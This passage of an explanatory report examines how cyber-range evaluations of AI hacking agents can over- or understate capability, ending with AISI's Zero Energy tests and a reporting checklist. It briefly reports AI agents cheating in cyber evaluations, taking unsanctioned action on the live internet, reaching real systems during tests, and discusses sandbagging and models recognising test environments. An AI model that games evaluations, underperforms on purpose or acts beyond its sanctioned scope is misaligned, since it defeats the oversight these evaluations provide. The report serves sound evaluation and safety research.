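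Incalmo did much worse on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents and ten paid professionals access to a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing.

This suggests that the emulated networks overstated Incalmo's ability, but the two tests also used different models. Lin's team ran Incalmo with GPT-5, which Singer's team couldn't test because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. The university's network also had at least 160 times as many hosts as any of the emulated networks.

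Other agents did well there. Lin and colleagues scored each confirmed weakness on its severity and how hard it was to find and exploit. Their own harness, ARTEMIS, came second overall with 95.2 points when it used a mixture of models, and the professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4.

The results for GPT-5 show how a simple test can hide a large difference between harnesses:

| Harness with GPT-5 | Cybench puzzles solved | Points on the live network |
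|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the small gap on the puzzles to chance. Each puzzle uses a single machine, so planning and note-taking matter less than they do on a network with thousands of hosts. However, each version of ARTEMIS ran only once on the live network, so the size of the gap there is uncertain.

The live test was also simplified. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The rules banned phishing, everyone received a student account, and only the first ten hours counted. Using a real network therefore removed some biases, particularly the planted path, but not others.

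### Weaknesses that nobody planned

The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses in the university's network, and most were found by only one or two people. Each professional found at least one that gave administrator-level access. A range with a single planted path has far less variety.

One of the weaknesses was in an old server-management page with such outdated encryption that modern browsers refused to open it. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line, set its download tool to ignore the problem and got in. In another case, most of the professionals took over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page that ARTEMIS couldn't use properly. Such oddities can help or hinder an agent, and range designers are unlikely to think of many of them.

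Scoring can also leave out real but unplanned weaknesses. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes crediting agents for every valid flaw they report. An AI judge compares each report with a list compiled by experts, who add new flaws as they confirm them. The team tested the method on three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 108 listed flaws in total.

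One of the three, taken from a benchmark in which the only goal is to capture a flag, contained 20 valid flaws. Flag scoring would give an agent no credit for the other flaws it found. No combination of harness and model found all the listed flaws in a single run. When Conde and colleagues pooled three runs of the Strix harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of flaws found was nearly twice that of an average run.

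AgentCyberRange's web application tests have the same problem. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, but received no credit because the flaw wasn't on the list of scored flaws. Counting every reported flaw is also risky, because many will be minor and some may not exist. In a range, it makes sense to score the main objective and separately list any confirmed compromises outside the planted path.

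### Why the studies can't be compared directly

It would be tempting to rank these results by realism and see how success changes.

| Study | Network | Model | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | 40 emulated, no defenders | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 to 54 minutes for successful attacks | At least one important asset in 37 networks |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | 30 emulated hosts, no defenders | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 hour | 20 of 30 flags |
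| Liu and colleagues | 8 emulated, some defences | GPT-5.5 | Up to 2 hours | 31.7% of targets |
| Lin and colleagues | Live university network | Mixture of models | 10 hours | 95.2 points, second place |

The measures differ too much to confirm the apparent fall in scores as the emulated networks become more realistic. On one of Singer's networks, which has seven important assets, an agent that always captured exactly one would score 100% by Singer's measure and 14% by the share of assets captured. The points scored on the live network can't be converted into either measure.

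The models, harnesses and time limits also differ, so a network may look easier than it is because the model tested on it was newer, or harder than it is because the time limit was short.

Comparisons within one paper can have the same problem. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report that models scored about 70% on security knowledge questions but only 20–40% in contests where they had to attack and defend systems. The contests are more realistic, but they also involve many steps, the use of tools and an opponent, so the gap doesn't show the effect of realism alone.

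### An experiment that would isolate realism

A better experiment would keep the agent, prompt, time limit and scoring the same and change one feature of one network. The evaluator could start with the accountancy firm's range and add irrelevant hosts, a defender, accidental weaknesses, cloud accounts and simulated employees who sometimes open attachments. The agent would have to break in from outside. Six other versions would each make one simplification:

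- remove the irrelevant hosts
- remove the defender
- grant a foothold
- stop the employees from opening attachments
- remove the cloud accounts
- fix the accidental weaknesses, leaving only the planted path.

The difference between each simplified version's score and the full version's would estimate the effect of its simplification. The scripted solver should complete the planted path on every version with the defender paused, to confirm that simplifying the network hasn't broken the path.

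Features can interact, so removing one from a realistic network may have a different effect from adding it to a bare one. For example, irrelevant hosts probably matter more when a defender is watching, because scanning them sets off more alarms. The evaluator could check this by also building a bare version and adding one feature at a time.

The main obstacle is cost. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% takes about 93 independent runs per version. At Zero Energy's $429 a run, the seven versions would cost about $279,000, not including tests of additions to a bare network.

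A factorial design is cheaper because it changes several features together in a balanced pattern. With 12 runs of each of 16 combinations, every feature is present in 96 runs and absent in 96, so all 192 runs help estimate the effect of each of the six features. The total cost is about $82,000. But if the defender stops nearly every attack, the half of the runs that include it will reveal little about the other features. Scoring partial progress and testing the defender separately both help.

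Measuring the effect of a time limit takes little extra testing. If the evaluator records when the agent reaches each milestone, a 24-hour run also shows what the score would have been after two hours. This works only if the agent doesn't know the limit, since it might otherwise pace itself.

The results would still apply to only one network and would be affected by the designers' assumptions. If they assume that simulated employees open 30% of attachments, the measured effect of phishing will depend heavily on that figure. It would be better to base the figure on data from real organisations.

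### Likely direction of bias for each simplification

The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has published the full experiment. The studies also used older models than the ones that broke into Zero Energy, so their success rates are out of date and the size of each bias may have changed.

| Simplification | Likely effect on the score | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed planted path | Overstates for well-secured organisations | Weak: a strong argument, but no controlled test |
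| Few irrelevant hosts | Overstates | Moderate: agents wasted steps on decoys, but nobody varied the number of decoys alone |
| No defenders | Overstates | Fairly strong for the direction, weak for the size |
| Granted foothold | Overstates | Weak: in one network, the attacker twice failed to get past the perimeter |
| Detailed hints in the prompt | Overstates | Fairly strong: all six models did better with them on the same ranges |
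| Few accidental weaknesses | Understates for poorly maintained networks | Moderate: professionals found 49 weaknesses in one live network |
| Nobody to deceive | Understates | Weak: in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent sent 21 phishing emails, but the range had no user activity to make them work |
| No cloud services | Unclear, since they add both routes and protections | None in these studies |
| No Windows domain | Unclear | Weak: domains are common, but nobody tested the same network with and without one |
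| Short time limit | Understates, unless the agent stops early anyway | Moderate: one attacker took over 3 hosts in its first session and 16 after five |
| Credit only for planned objectives | Understates | Moderate: agents found valid flaws that earned nothing |

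## Deciding what a range result can support

Whether a bias matters depends on the claim. Twelve successes on an undefended network may prove that a model can carry out a particular attack, but they are very weak evidence of how often it would succeed against a bank. Evaluators draw five kinds of conclusion from range results, and each needs a different mix of realism and repeatability.

| Claim | Realism needed | Repeatability needed |
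|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do this at least once | Moderate. Whatever makes the task hard has to be real. | Low. One confirmed success is enough. |
| Rate: the model succeeds in a certain share of attempts | High if the rate is meant to apply to real organisations | High. It takes many runs on several builds. |
| Comparison: model A beats model B | Moderate. The range has to test the skills in question. | High. Both models need the same builds, limits and rules. |
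| Trend: capability is rising over time | Moderate, as for a comparison | Very high. The test has to stay equally difficult for months or years. |
| Inability: the model can't do this in the real world | Very high. The range has to offer every kind of opening a real attacker could use. | High, because even rare successes matter |

One success is enough to support a capability claim, but it has to be genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the transcript to check that the agent attacked the network and didn't, for example, find the answer in a leftover file.

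A rare event may take many runs to appear. In the test behind its August 2026 incident report, AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the challenge only 12 times would have had a 36% chance of seeing no such action. The runs covered several models, so the rate for any one of them may have been higher or lower.

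A comparison between two models can be useful even if the range has some unrealistic features, because both models face them, but it needs more runs than evaluators usually make. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview at first succeeded three times in ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three successes for GPT-5.5, while gentic.news reports two. With so few runs, neither figure is enough to rank the two models.

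Measured trends depend on the compute budget as well as the range. AISI found that raising the limits on computing power changed how fast the best models seemed to be improving. If an evaluator allows ten times as many tokens in autumn as in spring, part of any rise in scores may come from the larger budget. Keeping a low limit can also mislead, because it may hide improvement that appears only in long runs.

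### Why failure is weak evidence of inability

Developers can use inability claims to justify releasing a model. They may present them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on inability, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers in safety-critical industries keep their safety cases up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

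Researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI developed a template for applying this to hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, build the argument in four steps:

1. State the overall claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Describe risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
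3. Choose proxy tasks, which are tests that should predict performance in the real situation, and set a danger level. In the example, this is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
4. Test the model and show that it doesn't help the non-expert reach that level.

The argument treats a model's failure on a test as evidence that the model can't do the task in practice. This works only if the test tasks reflect real conditions and the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues include both conditions in their template and list possible reasons the argument could fail, which they call defeaters.

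A range result may understate what a model could do for an attacker, for several reasons. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Attackers may have better training data or a better harness than the evaluators, and the harness made a large difference in Singer's tests. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. To sandbag, a model would first have to recognise the test, but that is no longer much of an obstacle. In April 2026, AISI described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox despite initial countermeasures.

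Making the range harder weakens an inability argument. The template requires developers to test at least the easiest harmful attacks, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. A model that fails a hard test may still manage the easy attacks. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet the model averaged 94% on the individual network attack tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

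Repeating a failed test reduces uncertainty slowly. Twelve failures in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. It takes about 370 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%, and those runs would still cover only one range. Even a 1% success rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of breaking into at least one of 100 similar companies, assuming the attempts are independent.

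### The Zero Energy results

AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route through a company network that had passed a security design review and in which no attack path had been planted.

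AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as unrelated to the test. It was therefore reasonable to void the run. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to about 62%.

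### What the 74% lower limit leaves out

The interval accounts only for the chance error from making 12 runs instead of thousands. It assumes that any further runs would happen under the same conditions, including any faults.

A serious misconfiguration in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as Thesis9 explains. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. Every run had this advantage, so more runs would not have corrected for it.

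A random fault would have been less of a problem. If a backup job helps the agent in some runs and not in others, its effect averages out as the runs add up, and the interval reflects the variation. A fixed fault shifts every result in the same direction. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of runs with the extra access and 40% without it. The chance that twelve runs with the extra access all succeed would be 54%. After 1,200 such runs, the interval would narrow to about 94% to 96%, but it would still estimate the success rate with the extra access rather than the 40% rate without it.

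Evaluators need other checks to find faults that are present in every run. They can try connections that the network should block, compare the firewall rules with the specification, and read successful transcripts for access that the agent shouldn't have had. A second team that reruns the original images will reproduce the fault, but a team that builds its own range from the written design probably won't, unless the fault is in the design.

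The interval also doesn't account for differences between networks, because all 23 successful runs took place on one network design. Suppose the Astra models could take over half of all hardened networks every time, but always failed on the rest. AISI would have had an even chance of building one of the vulnerable networks, and the models would then have succeeded in every run, as they did.

Thesis9 notes that in every run, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks, which gave the agents fewer possible ways in but also less to search through. The agents had no internet access, which may have held them back, but AISI had switched off Windows protections, which may have made the attack easier.

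### Which claims survive

The results support a narrower capability claim, that both Astra models can take over a hardened emulated network from an internal starting point when nobody responds to the attack. The models also went beyond repeating known techniques by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. According to Thesis9, AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It is still unknown whether the models could have broken in from outside.

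The success rate of at least 74% applies only to Zero Energy as AISI ran it. It can't be used to estimate the rate at real companies, even hardened ones.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is convincing. Even three failed attempts by Sol would have been strong evidence. If Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good and three of 15 runs failed, all three failures would fall in Sol's runs only about once in 455 times. But the comparison holds only for the limits and prompts that AISI used. Thesis9 says AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

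Success rates can't rank the two Astra models, because both succeeded every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost were less than half GPT-6 Astra's, which is good evidence that it was more efficient. The strength of that evidence depends on how much time and cost varied between runs. Time and cost also depend partly on the provider's servers and prices.

The results support a rising trend in OpenAI's models, since Sol came out only in July 2026. They don't show how fast capability is growing, because the scores went straight from no successes to all successes. Adding results from The Last Ones doesn't solve this, since AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than that range. A series of tasks of different lengths is better suited to measuring the rate of growth. On its narrow set of cyber tasks, AISI found that the length of task models can complete on their own has been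 doubling every few months.

Sol's failures don't support an inability claim, for the reasons given earlier.

AISI plans to use two starting points in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. The starting point matters because the chance of a complete attack from outside is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over from there. An agent that gets in 30% of the time and always succeeds afterwards has an overall success rate of 30%. The current results are mostly about taking over after getting in. Testing the two stages separately will work best if the foothold AISI grants resembles one that an outside attacker could gain.

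### A floor for capability, with doubts about defended networks

According to Thesis9, AISI says people should read the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than Zero Energy showed. This is a reasonable claim about capability, since better tools or more time could reveal further abilities but couldn't undo the successes. But the success rate against real companies could be lower than on the range, because those companies may have active defenders and don't give attackers a head start.

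Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra are also direct evidence for caution. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so their results don't necessarily conflict.

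Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51% for evasion, or avoiding security defences, but their results on Zero Energy were as far apart as possible. The skills that separated them on Zero Energy were therefore probably not the ones needed to stay hidden from a security team, so results on Zero Energy may be weak evidence of progress against well-monitored networks.

The real attacks reported so far are poor evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do without its safeguards. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency attributes their lower cost largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers.

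Some decisions need stronger evidence than others. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical, its highest level, if the model can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. Results from one emulated network with some protections switched off are limited evidence that a model meets the second criterion and even weaker evidence that it meets the first. But OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level in its early assessment of Astra, and a developer can reasonably add safeguards on that basis. A developer would need much stronger evidence to remove safeguards on the grounds that a model lacks the ability.

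### A reporting checklist

A report on a range test should state:

- the claim, and the real network and attacker it is about
- the agent's starting access, and who or what responded to the attack
- the model version, harness, safeguards, internet access, and limits on time and tokens
- the number of builds, and the successes, failures and void runs on each
- the interval, and which sources of variation it covers
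- every known difference from the intended design, and which runs it affected
- how someone confirmed that the successes were genuine
- anything missing from the range that could change the conclusion.

The model sentences below use the accountancy firm's range and invented results.

| Claim | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Capability | "Starting from an employee's workstation, with nobody watching the alerts, model A took over the domain at least once, and a reviewer confirmed the route from the transcript." |
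| Rate | "Model A succeeded in 28 of 40 runs on five builds of this range, or 70% (95% interval 44% to 90%, allowing for differences between builds)." |
| Comparison | "On the same five builds and with the same limits, model A succeeded in 28 of 40 runs and model B in 12 of 40, a lead of 40 percentage points (95% interval about 21 to 59)." |
| Trend | "On an unchanged version of this range, with the same harness and token limit, the newest model from this developer succeeded in 8 of 40 runs in March and 28 of 40 in October." |
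| Inability | "Model C failed all 40 runs, so its success rate on this range is probably below 9%, but this does not show that it would fail against a real firm." |
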